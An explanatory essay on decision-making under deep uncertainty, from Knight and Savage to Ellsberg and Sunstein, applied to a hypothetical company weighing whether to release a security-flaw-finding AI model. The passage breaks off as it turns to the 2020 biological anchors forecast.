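# Deep uncertainty in AI forecasting and AI policy

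## Risk, uncertainty and the work of setting up a decision

People face deep uncertainty when they must make a decision but do not know, or cannot agree on, how their actions lead to outcomes, how likely those outcomes are, or how good or bad each one would be. This definition comes from a 2003 book by three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) still uses it. Research on deep uncertainty developed around problems such as water supply and climate adaptation, where people have to build infrastructure now for a climate that nobody can predict in detail.

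Textbook decision analysis starts from a list of options, a list of possible states of the world and a probability for each state. People who forecast AI or make policy for it seldom have these, because there are few comparable past cases and well-informed people disagree about what belongs on the lists.

Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Software makers could use it to find and repair their own flaws, but criminals could use it to break in. The company can keep the model to itself, sell access through a service it monitors, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) so that anyone can download and run it.

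### Odds with and without a record

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), while trying to explain why firms make profits at all. He reasoned that if business people could calculate the chance of every loss, they would budget for losses as they do for rent, and competition would eliminate profit. He concluded that profit must come from a kind of ignorance that calculation cannot remove. To identify that ignorance, he asked how people arrive at a probability and distinguished three situations.

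People can calculate that a fair die has a one in six chance of landing on six without having to throw it, because the throws are alike in every respect that matters. Knight called this *a priori* probability.

No one can deduce the chance that a given building will burn this year, but an insurer can estimate it from how many similar buildings burned in the past. Knight called this statistical probability. It can mislead when the cases being compared are not similar enough. In an example Knight borrowed, American soldiers in the Philippines died at a lower rate than the general population of the United States. This does not show that the islands were a healthy place to live, because the general population includes the old and the sick, and an army mostly does not.

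A manufacturer who is thinking of enlarging his factory measures what he can and makes an estimate. He cannot deduce how likely the estimate is to be wrong, and there are too few cases like his to count. For estimates, Knight wrote, there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". In his next chapter he reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Economists now call the second kind Knightian uncertainty, usually meaning that someone can list the possible outcomes but has no well-founded probabilities for them. Townsend et al. (2024) read Knight as meaning something more radical, a doubt about what is possible at all.

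The company with the flaw-finding model is in much the same position as the manufacturer. It could work out what share of earlier AI model releases led to serious harm, but those models were worse at finding flaws, and this release is worrying because the new model is better at it.

Knight did not think the boundaries were sharp. Nothing is wholly unique, so people can always form a class of past cases if they interpret similarity loosely enough. The practical question is therefore whether a given reference class (the set of past cases that supplies a base rate) deserves any trust. Knight also noticed that people put numbers on their estimates, and that these numbers look exactly like real odds. Suppose one man knows only that an urn holds red and black balls, while another knows that it holds three red balls for every black one. If the first man has to bet, he will bet as though the chances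 were even. His 50% is usable, but it reflects his ignorance, and it looks the same as a 50% that someone reached by counting.

Another way to find a class, and one that matters for forecasting, is to collect past judgements by the person making the estimate instead of situations like the present one. Knight thought businesses constantly relied on this when deciding whom to hire and whom to believe. It works best when the past judgements were about roughly the same sort of question, a condition that is hard to meet for events that have never happened.

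John Maynard Keynes reached a similar view by thinking about how far ahead people have to look. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) explained that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, while life expectancy is slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. He called the prospect of a European war uncertain, along with the price of copper twenty years on and "the obsolescence of a new invention". Of such things, he wrote, "We simply do not know." In *Risk and uncertainty*, Dow (2019) stresses that for Keynes uncertainty was normal and calculable risk was the special case, and that people could still have better or worse grounds for a belief.

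Keynes also described what people do when they have to act despite this uncertainty. They assume that the present is a better guide to the future than experience warrants, treat current prices and opinions as a correct summary of what is coming, and copy everybody else. People do similar things in AI forecasting when they extend a recent trend, infer expectations from share prices, or rely on the median answer to a survey. These habits may be the best anyone has, but Keynes warned that opinions with so little basis can change suddenly and violently.

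A follower of the rival school would answer that none of this stops anyone from deciding. They would say that the manufacturer acts, so he must treat some outcomes as more likely than others, and a patient questioner could work out his odds from his choices. Knight would have agreed with most of that, since he insisted that people act on their degree of confidence. But he denied that a number must have evidence behind it just because people act on it. A company that says there is a "10% chance of serious misuse" has told the public how likely it thinks misuse is, but it should still explain where the 10% came from.

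### Who draws up the table

Decision theorists usually write a decision as a matrix, with options as rows, states of the world as columns and an outcome in each cell. The company's matrix might look like this.

| | Repairs outrun break-ins | Break-ins outrun repairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Publish the weights** | Software becomes safer everywhere, at no charge | Widespread damage, and no way to recall the model |
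| **Sell monitored access** | Paying customers become safer | Some damage; the company can cut off abusers |
| **Keep the model** | Makers miss repairs they could have had | Criminals gain nothing from this model, and makers get no help from it |

From here the standard method is mechanical. Give each column a probability and each cell a number for how good it is (its utility), and then, for each row, multiply and add:

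expected utility = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂

The best option is the row with the highest total. Other rules, for people who have no probabilities, also start from a table like this one.

Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, distinguishes structuring a decision from choosing. Structuring means producing the table by thinking of the options, identifying the contingencies that matter, and dividing those contingencies into columns. Choosing means picking a row. Nearly all of decision theory concerns choosing, even the theories that philosophers and economists designed for severe uncertainty. Replacing a single probability with a range relaxes one demand on the decision maker, but someone still has to define the columns those probabilities apply to.

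Engineers have had to take structuring decisions more seriously, and Helgeson collects some of their methods. In a study of the reservoirs that supply Boston, a team led by Casey Brown started from the existing system and a standard for it, a 95% chance of meeting demand in any given year. They then calculated which combinations of rainfall and temperature would make the system fail that standard. This sorted possible climates into two categories, which Helgeson labels "Too Dry" and "Wet Enough", so climate scientists need to judge only how likely the climate is to fall into one or the other. That is much easier than the more obvious procedure of forecasting the region's climate in as much detail as possible and then asking which water system suits the forecast.

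The company could do the same by picking the option it currently favours, deciding how much damage it could accept, and asking what would have to be true of attackers and software makers for the damage to exceed that amount.

This has two drawbacks. "Too Dry" covers both a system that meets demand in 90% of years and one that meets it in only 30%, and nobody can assign a single value to a cell that holds both. The columns also suit the option that the analysts started from and may work poorly for judging the others. Helgeson's engineers deal with this by redrawing the table several times, each time around a different option.

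The options in the rows need work too. In another of Helgeson's examples, planners at Schiphol airport in Amsterdam started with a proposal to adjust the runways and build a new one. They then planned a response to each thing they thought could go wrong. For instance, if emissions from aircraft using the airport rose by more than 10%, landing fees for more polluting planes would go up. This produced an option that nobody had listed. "Sell monitored access" could similarly become "sell monitored access, and suspend it if confirmed break-ins pass a fixed number".

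Helgeson concludes that the deeper the uncertainty, the more of the difficulty lies in structuring the decision. His main evidence is that applied researchers put most of their effort there, which is suggestive but could also reflect what computers are good at. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, reasonably object that structuring a decision can't be cleanly separated from choosing, because any method for laying out a problem has to assume something about what a good decision is. The 95% line in Boston, for example, is a value judgement, and the analysts drew it before anyone had begun to choose. The distinction still seems useful for finding out why two competent analysts reach opposite conclusions about AI. Often they agree about how to choose but have set up the decision differently.

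### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage did more than anyone to justify the multiply-and-add method, and he openly acknowledged its limits. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) explains the method with an omelette. A cook has already broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be good or rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The decision table has a row for each of these three actions and a column for each of the egg's two possible states.

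The cook may not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelette. Savage's answer was to add columns. There are then four states, because the egg is either good or rotten, and one rotten egg either is or is not enough to spoil the omelette. Any doubt about an outcome can be handled this way, by dividing the states further, but the number of states grows quickly. A dozen eggs, each good or rotten, have 2¹² = 4,096 possible states. If the company has ten yes-or-no doubts about its release, it needs 1,024 columns, and with three options it has 3,072 cells to fill in. The number of options grows too, since a complete option has to specify what the company will do after each thing that might happen.

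Taken to its limit, Savage's "Look before you leap" principle would require a person to choose one policy now for their whole life, covering every detail and every possible state of the world. He called that "utterly ridiculous" and added that nobody could even plan a picnic that way. In practice, people work with a "small world", a simplified model closed enough that they can list and examine all its states before deciding.

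Closing the model leaves the uncertainty outside it in place. Savage imagined a man called Jones choosing between a sedan and a convertible at the same price. The convertible is worth having only if Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and either car is a mistake if a member of his family falls ill and he needs the money. Each "outcome" listed as known in the small table is therefore a gamble in the larger world. The company's cell "Some damage; the company can cut off abusers" is also a gamble, because the result depends on how quickly the company would notice the abuse and whether the abusers would come back under another name.

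Savage could not give criteria for deciding where to close the model, and he suspected that no complete criteria exist. *Making decisions in large worlds* takes him to have held firmly that the theory is valid only in a small world, but his own text is a little less strict. He thought that choosing a small world was a matter of judgement and experience, and that in practice people agreed about it fairly well. This is surely right for omelettes and cars, but there is no such agreement about AI. Some people would close the company's model around this one release, while others would insist on including what rival developers do next, and the two groups can reach different answers even if neither miscalculates.

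### How deep the uncertainty goes, and where it sits

The word "uncertain" covers several conditions that call for different treatment. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) arranges them on a scale from perfect knowledge, which nobody attains, to total ignorance.

| Level | What people know | In the company's case |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical uncertainty | Statistics describe the doubt adequately | How often the model misses a flaw, measured on thousands of known flaws |
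| Scenario uncertainty | A range of outcomes, but no probabilities, because the mechanisms are poorly understood | Whether repairs or break-ins run ahead after release |
| Recognised ignorance | Neither the mechanisms nor the statistics, and only a weak basis for scenarios | How people will write and secure software after ten years of such models |
| Total ignorance | People do not know what they do not know | No example is possible, since to name one is to recognise it |

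Mogensen and Thorstad match the top row with what decision theorists call "risk" and the second row with "uncertainty". There is less agreement about where deep uncertainty begins. Under the 2003 definition, uncertainty is deep if the parties cannot agree on probabilities, so the second row may already qualify. Marchau and colleagues use a later version of the scale, in which a handful of plausible futures without probabilities is a milder condition, and only cases with very many plausible futures, or with none that anyone can specify, are called "deep".

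The level is only half of the description, because uncertainty also has a location. Walker and colleagues distinguish the places in a model where it can sit:

- The boundary, or context: what the analysts include at all. Does the company's model cover a rival that may publish something similar in three months?
- The structure: which things affect which. Does the number of break-ins depend mainly on how many flaws there are, or on how many capable criminals there are?
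- The parameters: the numbers that the analysts hold fixed, such as the share of reported flaws that software makers repair within a month.
- The input data: what the analysts feed in. Records of past break-ins come from victims who noticed and were willing to report it.

A model can be reliable in one of these places and unreliable in another. The company might know the repair rate to within a percentage point but have the boundary completely wrong. A narrow margin of error can therefore mislead. Walker and colleagues point out that anyone who reports only statistical uncertainty is assuming that the relationships in the model are about right and that the old data resemble the new situation. A more elaborate model does not necessarily help. If the data are not sufficient to estimate the extra parameters precisely, the results may become less certain, even though the model fits the past very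 well.

A model of a decision may leave out something that matters. Mogensen and Thorstad describe unawareness as the failure to consider or conceive of a state, option or outcome that bears on the decision. The company might not think of giving the makers of the most widely used software three months' access to its AI model before anyone else gets it. Helgeson quotes the psychologist Jonathan Baron on such missing options: "I cannot choose it if I do not think of it". The company might also fail to foresee that software makers could receive more reports of flaws than they have staff to read.

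Unawareness distorts the probabilities. Those of the listed columns have to add up to one, so a state that nobody has listed gets a probability of zero, even though nobody has judged it impossible. The company could add a column headed "something else" and give it 15%, but it would have no idea what to write in the cells beneath it.

### Why AI strains the table

The shortage of past cases makes probabilities harder to estimate. Companies have been releasing general-purpose AI models for only a few years, so there are few similar releases to compare. An analyst can add older technologies, such as encryption software or the printing press, but each addition makes the group less similar. The same problem arises with Knight's soldiers, but here there is less hope of sorting the population into groups of similar cases.

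Disputes about mechanisms affect the cells. Two security experts can accept the same test results for the flaw-finding model and still disagree about what follows, because one thinks attackers lack flaws to exploit and the other thinks they lack time and nerve. More testing of the model will not settle this. Research may even widen the disagreement because, as Walker and colleagues note, new knowledge sometimes shows that a process is more complicated than people had thought.

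The system also keeps changing, which makes older data less reliable. Figures on how fast software makers repair flaws, for example, come from a period when people found most of those flaws by hand. Even a long record can become unreliable if conditions change. Marchau and colleagues recall Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, telling Congress in October 2008 that he had found a flaw in his model of how the world works, after forty years or more of evidence that it worked very well. AI models and the habits of their users change much faster than financial systems did.

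The last strain comes from other people's reactions. Forecasts for the Channel Tunnel between England and France badly overestimated its traffic, partly because, according to Marchau and colleagues, most studies left out what competitors would do. Ferry operators changed their prices and low-cost airlines appeared. Twenty years after opening in 1994, the tunnel still had not reached the predicted number of passengers. An AI company's release likewise prompts rivals to hurry, regulators to act, and criminals and software makers to change how they work.

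Helgeson notes that the standard method requires states and options to be independent, meaning that which column comes true must not depend on which row the decision maker picks. The company's table violates this condition, because whether repairs keep ahead of break-ins depends heavily on whether the company publishes the weights. The company can fix the table by rewriting the columns as conditional statements, such as "repairs would keep ahead if the weights were public" and "repairs would keep ahead if only paying customers had access". The two columns then become four, one for each combination of true and false. The company will see how repairs fare only under the option it picks, so even afterwards it will not know for certain which of the four columns was true.

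## Choosing without known probabilities: a model release worked through

Suppose the company with the flaw-finding model must choose among three options: release the weights now, stage the release (monitored access for vetted customers first, wider access later if little goes wrong), or withhold the model. Suppose too that the only fact that matters is whether freely available weights would do more for attackers than for the people repairing software. The state is harmful if they would and benign if they would not. Both states describe what would happen if the weights were public, so neither depends on what the company does.

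The payoffs here are fictional. They measure utility, and zero stands for a world in which nobody trained the model.

| | Benign | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Release** | 100 | −200 |
| **Staged release** | 70 | −40 |
| **Withhold** | 20 | 10 |

Withholding scores a little above zero because the company can still use the model to repair its own software. The choice depends mostly on the differences between the scores. Staged release scores 50 more than withholding in the benign state and 50 less in the harmful state. Full release scores only 30 more than staged release in the benign state and 160 less in the harmful state.

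### Scoring with a probability

Call the probability of the harmful state p. The expected utilities are then:

- release: 100(1 − p) − 200p = 100 − 300p
- staged release: 70(1 − p) − 40p = 70 − 110p
- withhold: 20(1 − p) + 10p = 20 − 10p

Release and staged release are equally good when 30 = 190p, so p is about 0.16. Staged release and withholding are equally good when 50 = 100p, so p is 0.5. The company should therefore release the model if it thinks the probability of harm is below about 16%, stage the release if it thinks the probability is between 16% and 50%, and withhold the model if it thinks the probability is higher.

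The company only has to know which of the three bands p falls in. Two advisers who put the chance of harm at 20% and 45% would recommend the same option, because both estimates fall in the same band. Estimates of 12% and 20% are closer together but fall in different bands, so advisers who gave those would disagree about what to do.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) recommends that regulators use a similar check, called breakeven analysis. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should go ahead, even with no idea where in that range the benefits fall. He concedes that the method fails when the range is so wide that it includes both very good and disastrous outcomes.

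The bands also depend on the payoffs. If the worst payoff in the table were −2,000 instead of −200, full release would stop being the best option at a probability of about 1.5%. People who argue about whether a model is 5% or 10% likely to cause serious harm may actually disagree about how bad the harm would be.

### Scoring without one

Suppose the company thinks that any figure for p would be a fabrication. Several rules let it choose anyway.

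Under maximin, the company finds the worst value in each row and picks the option whose worst value is highest. The worst values are −200, −40 and 10, so the company withholds. Maximin needs little information because the company only has to rank the outcomes, not judge how much worse one is than another. But it ignores every value except the worst in each row, so the company would withhold even if release were worth a million in the benign state.

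Under the opposite rule, maximax, the company compares the best cell in each row and releases the model. The economist Leonid Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of each row's best and worst cells, with the weight on the best cell expressing the company's degree of optimism. In this table the best cell is always the benign one, so a weight of 0.7 on it ranks the options exactly as a 30% chance of harm would, even though the company never stated a probability of harm.

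Under minimax regret, the company finds the best result it could get in each state and measures how far each option falls short of it. It then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

| Regret | Benign | Harmful | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release** | 0 | 210 | 210 |
| **Staged release** | 30 | 50 | **50** |
| **Withhold** | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Under minimax regret, the company stages the release. Unlike maximin, this rule counts missed benefits as losses, so withholding the model does badly. It also always compares an option with the best alternative, whereas robust satisficing requires only that an option do well enough across many states.

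### Holding several probabilities at once

A company usually knows something about the probability of harm. Its test results, advisers and experience with weaker models may rule out a probability of 95% without singling out any one number. It can then use a set of priors, such as every p from 0.05 to 0.3.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gives the best-known rule for this situation. A decision-maker calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution in the set, then chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. The rule reduces to ordinary expected utility if the set contains only one distribution, and to maximin if it contains every p from 0 to 1.

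| Expected utility | p = 0.05 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release** | 85 | 10 | −80 |
| **Staged release** | 64.5 | 37 | 4 |
| **Withhold** | 19.5 | 17 | 14 |

With probabilities from 0.05 to 0.3, the lowest figures are 10 for full release, 37 for staged release and 17 for withholding, so the company chooses staged release, which has the highest. If it widens the range to 0.6, the lowest figures fall to −80, 4 and 14, and it withholds the model.

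The 0.05 does not affect either answer. All three options do worse as harm becomes more likely, so each option's lowest figure always comes from the highest probability in the range, and the most pessimistic adviser the company takes seriously in effect decides. The choice therefore depends on who counts as credible, which the rule does not define. A company that wanted to release the model could justify doing so by dismissing enough pessimists.

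Cautious rules of this kind also tend to favour doing nothing. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2008), in *Probability and Uncertainty in Economic Modeling*, illustrate this with an asset that pays $1 in one state and loses $1 in the other. An investor thinks the good state has a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Her lowest expected value is −$0.20 if she buys, using the probability of 0.4, and also −$0.20 if she sells short, using 0.6. So she will buy only if someone pays her at least 20 cents to take the asset, sell only if she gets at least 20 cents for it, and do nothing in between. An investor with a single probability would buy below one price and sell above it. An investor can leave a portfolio alone with modest consequences, but it is less clear that a company deciding whether to release a powerful model has an equivalent option.

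### How the table can settle the answer

So far the company has kept the same table and changed the rule. It can also keep the rule and change the table.

Suppose someone points out that a rival may soon publish a similar model with no safeguards. In this third state the rival's release does the harm, and the payoffs are −60 for release, −50 for staged release and −150 for withholding. Withholding does worst because software makers have fixed none of the flaws in their software when the rival's model appears, while staged release gives them a head start. The worst payoffs for the three options are now −200, −50 and −150. A company that follows maximin therefore switches from withholding to staged release, although nobody has changed their mind about how dangerous its own model is.

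The maximin choice would change even if the chance of the rival's release were one in a million. Under expected utility, the effect of adding the rival state is in proportion to its probability. If that state has a 20% chance, staged release is best when the chance of the original harmful state is between about 12% and 60%, instead of between 16% and 50%. If it has a one-in-a-million chance, the ranges hardly change. The maximin choice therefore depends heavily on which columns people include. A real danger that someone had overlooked should count, but a determined lobbyist on either side can always think of another column to add.

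Minimax regret still selects staged release after this change, since staged release still has the smallest maximum regret. Its weakness is that its choice can depend on which other options are listed in the rows. To see this, we can return to the two-state table and add an emergency shutdown, in which the company keeps the model and persuades the operators of exposed systems to take them offline until the flaws are gone. The shutdown has a payoff of −50 in the benign state, where it is very disruptive and there was no danger, and 60 in the harmful state.

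| Regret | Benign | Harmful | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release** | 0 | 260 | 260 |
| **Staged release** | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| **Withhold** | 80 | 50 | **80** |
| **Emergency shutdown** | 150 | 0 | 150 |

Adding the shutdown raises the standard in the harmful column from 10 to 60. Staged release now falls 100 short there, so the company switches to withholding. The company does not intend to order the shutdown, which ranks third of the four options, but listing it has reversed the order of staged release and withholding even though their payoffs have not changed.

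The shutdown shows how much better the company could do in the harmful state, which explains why the regrets change. A defender of the rule might cite this to justify changing the choice between staged release and withholding, but it is a poor reason because the company learns nothing new about what either would lead to.

The principle of insufficient reason assigns equal probabilities to states when there are no grounds for thinking one more likely than another, but the resulting choice depends on how the states are divided. In the two-state table, staged release and withholding both score 15. If we split the benign state into "attackers lack skill" and "software makers are quick", leaving the payoffs unchanged, each of the three states has a probability of one third. The chance of harm is then 33%, and staged release scores 33.3 against 16.7 for withholding. If we instead split the harmful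 state into "criminal gangs benefit" and "hostile governments benefit", the chance of harm is 67%, and withholding scores 13.3 against −3.3 for staged release.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, make the same point with a lecture called "Cydophines and Abordites". If you don't know what either word means and are asked whether all cydophines are abordites, you might say 50%. But the two classes could be related in at least four ways, and spreading your belief evenly over those gives a different answer. Sunstein calls the principle of spreading belief evenly "essentially arbitrary", and this seems right wherever people have to invent the list of states rather than read it off an object such as a die.

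### The Bayesian objection

None of these changes would cause problems for a company that had a probability for every state. Adding a row would not change the order of the old ones, because each row's expected utility is calculated separately. Splitting a state would divide its probability between the parts. A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty with a single probability distribution and revises it as evidence comes in, would say this is to be expected, because any consistent chooser already acts on probabilities and refusing to state them only hides them.

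Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s argued for this by tying belief to betting. Suppose a director will pay 60 for a ticket worth 100 if the harmful state holds, and 60 for a ticket worth 100 if the benign state holds. If she buys both, she pays 120 and is certain to get back only 100. If she always quotes one price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket, she can rule out such losses only by quoting prices that obey the laws of probability.

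Savage gave a more general argument based on preferences. He laid down axioms that a sensible person would want their choices to satisfy. One is that the person can compare any two options and that the comparisons are transitive. Another, the sure-thing principle, is that a state in which two options give the same result should not affect the choice between them. For instance, if a court might block every kind of release, the value of that outcome should not affect whether the company prefers release or staged release. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all his axioms chooses *as if* they had a probability for every state and a utility for every outcome, and maximised expected utility.

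The rules for choosing without probabilities break these axioms. Minimax regret, for example, cannot give a stable ranking of options, as the emergency shutdown example showed.

The objection is strong in the release example. A company that withholds the model under maximin acts as a company would if it thought harm was at least 50% likely. If its directors would call that figure absurdly high, they should ask why they are acting as if it were right. Saying that they have no view about the probability does not seem like an adequate answer when the choice makes sense only for some probabilities.

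The betting argument is weaker against someone who holds a set of priors. A director whose range for harm is 5% to 30% would pay at most 5 for the ticket on harm and at most 70 for the ticket on no harm. Both tickets together would cost her at most 75 and return a certain 100, so nobody can guarantee her a loss by selling her these two tickets. But she avoids that loss by turning down many bets, and the company cannot turn down all three of its options.

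### Ellsberg's urns

In the Bayesian picture, it makes no difference whether a probability rests on ample evidence or none. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, the economist Ellsberg (1961) looked for cases in which thoughtful people treat the two kinds of probability differently.

Ellsberg described two urns. One holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and the other holds exactly 50 of each. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but for both colours they prefer to bet on the 50–50 urn. No probabilities fit this pattern, because it implies that red and black are each less than 50% likely in the unknown urn, and the two must add up to 100%. Knight's bettor treated an urn like the unknown one as even odds, but Ellsberg's respondents mostly did not.

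His more famous case uses one urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown mixture.

| You win $100 if the ball is | Chance of winning | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 1/3 | $33 |
| **Black** | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| **Red or yellow** | 1/3 to 1 | $33 |
| **Black or yellow** | 2/3 | $67 |

People commonly prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first pair with a prize for yellow added to both, so the sure-thing principle requires anyone who prefers red to black to prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" as well. For probabilities to explain both choices, red would have to be both more and less likely than black.

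Ranking the bets by their lowest expected value over a set of priors fits the pattern exactly, as the last column of the table shows. Maximin does not explain the pattern, because every bet has a worst outcome of $0. Minimax regret does not explain it either, because adding the prize for yellow leaves the regrets unchanged.

Ellsberg tried his questions on the leading theorists of the day. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the axioms, while Jacob Marschak broke them "cheerfully". Savage himself broke them and, after thinking it over, stood by his choices, though Ellsberg admitted that he had been "reluctant to try him again".

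This was weak evidence about how people in general behave. Ellsberg was asking colleagues hypothetical questions, and he said that controlled experiments should follow. But he mainly wanted to test Savage's claim that reasonable people would want to follow the axioms once they understood them. Some of the people he asked understood the axioms perfectly well and did not want to follow them. Their refusal shows that the axioms are less obvious than they look, but not that the people who broke them were right. The statistician Howard Raiffa, who was also tempted to break the axioms and was ashamed of it, thought these people needed more practice.

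Ellsberg concluded that in such situations many people act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than they think it is. His rule reflects this by taking a weighted average of two scores, the expected utility under a person's best estimate and the lowest expected utility over the range they consider reasonable. The weight on the best estimate is the person's confidence in it. Suppose the company's best estimate of the probability of harm is 10%, but it cannot rule out anything up to 60%. It would release the model if it had full confidence in its estimate and withhold it if it had none. With a weight of one half, staged release scores highest at 31.5, compared with 16.5 for withholding and −5 for release. Staged release remains the best choice for any weight between 0.2 and about 0.88, so even a rough idea of its confidence is enough for the company to decide.

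Ellsberg's respondents, however, know that exactly sixty balls are black or yellow, which fixes their set of priors. Nobody can give the company a similar guarantee that the true figure lies below 60%.

### Where the beliefs come from

Gilboa and colleagues accept Savage's theorem but complain that it requires people to have probabilities without specifying which ones. A person can be certain that smoking is harmless and still satisfy every axiom, as long as he bets accordingly. Two boards could look at the same test results for the flaw-finding model and settle on harm probabilities of 1% and 90%. Both would be consistent, even though the first would publish the weights and the second would withhold them.

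Savage's followers sometimes suggest that people can find their probabilities by examining their own preferences. Gilboa and colleagues reply that people sometimes need the probabilities before they can form a preference. Their example is Carol, who is starting a job and has to choose between two complicated pension plans. Someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream can consult his tastes, but Carol has no preference between the plans until she has worked out how likely various events are, so she can't infer those likelihoods from her preference. The company likewise wants to know how likely harm is because it doesn't know whether it would rather release the model.

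They also describe an admissions officer who gives each of two applicants a 60% chance of finishing a degree. One comes from a college that has sent her many similar students, about 60% of whom graduated. The other comes from a country she knows nothing about, so she has used the average for the whole programme. She may well be more willing to bet on the first applicant, and that doesn't seem foolish. A Bayesian can represent the difference by how quickly she would revise each figure after new evidence, but if she has to decide today, expected utility treats the two figures as the same.

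Gilboa and colleagues consider a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and cause others, and nobody knows the rates. They think it would be irrational for the official to pick a probability arbitrarily, act on it and then face the bereaved parents. Two common alternatives are to follow an accepted default or to plan for the worst case, but they admit that neither is fully rational. Relying on defaults protects whatever people already happen to be doing, and planning for the worst violates the sure-thing principle. They think there may be no perfectly rational choice in such cases, only a compromise between making choices that are consistent with one another and making choices that one can justify.

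Gilboa and colleagues find the axioms convincing in what Savage called a small world, where the states come naturally with the problem. In Ellsberg's two-urn case, an analyst has to construct the states. Each one must include the result of a draw from both urns, although the player draws from only one. The player is offered four bets, but Savage's method requires preferences over sixteen, and some of those bets could never be settled because they depend on a draw that did not take place. The company has the same difficulty because it will see only the outcome of the option it picks.

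They have the stronger argument about where probabilities come from. Their advice to use a default is less helpful for a new technology than for a vaccine, because people can disagree about what the default is. Critics of the company will say it should withhold the model until someone shows that release is safe, while the company may say that it has published its earlier models and needs a reason to stop. The worst-case approach is also limited, because its answer depends on which cases are on the list. Anyone who uses either approach still faces the Bayesian question of whether they would make the same choice if they thought harm was 10% likely, and whether they have grounds for thinking it is more likely than that.

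### Maximin for regulators

Maximin appeals to governments deciding about other people's technology because officials can defend it without giving a probability. Sunstein asks when that defence works, starting with the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule suitable only under three conditions: people cannot assign reliable probabilities, they care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept.

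The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned this into a version of the precautionary principle. In his illustration, which Sunstein repeats, option A gives you either $100 or a bullet, and option B gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B is plainly better. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, so a regulator need not guard against every imaginable disaster. Sunstein points out that this condition requires some judgment of probability, because calling a threat unrealistic means judging it very unlikely.

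Applied to the release table, Rawls's conditions count strongly against full release, with its −200, but do not clearly favour withholding over staged release. Withholding would give up 50 in the benign state, which is too much for the company, or the public on whose behalf a regulator acts, to "care little" about. The chooser must still judge whether staged release's −40 is hard to accept.

Sunstein considers the objection that maximin is trivial under these conditions, since everyone would give up a dollar to avoid an unquantifiable catastrophe. Real precautions cost far more, and he says that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Economists more often object that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow the rule. He replies that risk aversion presupposes odds, and here there are none. Milton Friedman claimed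 that people's choices always reveal probabilities. Sunstein answers that one could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but that this doesn't mean the dogs never face uncertainty.

These replies defend maximin only where people know nothing about the odds, and Sunstein says such cases are "pretty rare". Usually a regulator can say something like "above 1% and below 5%". If so, the economists' charge regains much of its force, because a regulator who plans only for the worst is ignoring information she has. Sunstein is blunter in his earlier *Maximin* (2020), where he says the rule is generally a bad idea for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being. He finds it attractive in four situations there, but in two of them ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already recommend eliminating the danger, either because the worst outcome is not improbable or because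 it is so terrible that even a tiny chance matters.

He suggests that regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Often they can answer both questions without probabilities. If a technology could yield $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst, a regulator following maximin would ban it, but a sensible regulator would allow it. He also imagines a society facing a long list of possible catastrophes with unknown odds, along with less severe but still extremely bad hazards that are up to 90% likely. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first catastrophe and have nothing left for the likely hazards.

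Sunstein nonetheless ends by endorsing strong protective measures when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he counts AI among such cases. He devotes many pages to the downsides of precautions, so it is surprising how readily he accepts that this approach may lead to too many of them ("well, so be it").

The rule has the most trouble with his case of a precaution that creates new dangers, also with unknown odds. Suppose a regulator forbids any option that might end in catastrophe, and counts any outcome below −45 as a catastrophe. In the two-state table, this bans release and permits the other two options. Once the rival's release is included, the worst outcomes for the three options are −200, −50 and −150, so the company may not publish the model, share it gradually or keep it to itself.

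Maximin proper avoids this problem because it ranks bad options as well as good ones, and it would still favour staged release. But it can't rank the options when they all have the same worst outcome. Some people fear that releasing a powerful model could lead to human extinction, and others fear that withholding it could too, by leaving the world without defences against somebody else's model. If a regulator takes both fears seriously, the worst outcomes tie, and to break the tie she has to judge which route to extinction is more likely.

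## Forecasting transformative AI from computing power: the 2020 biological anchors report

Transformative AI means AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody had built it by 2020, so forecasters had no past cases to count. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, based her forecast on computation, which can be measured. She asked when an AI project could first afford enough of it to train a transformative model.

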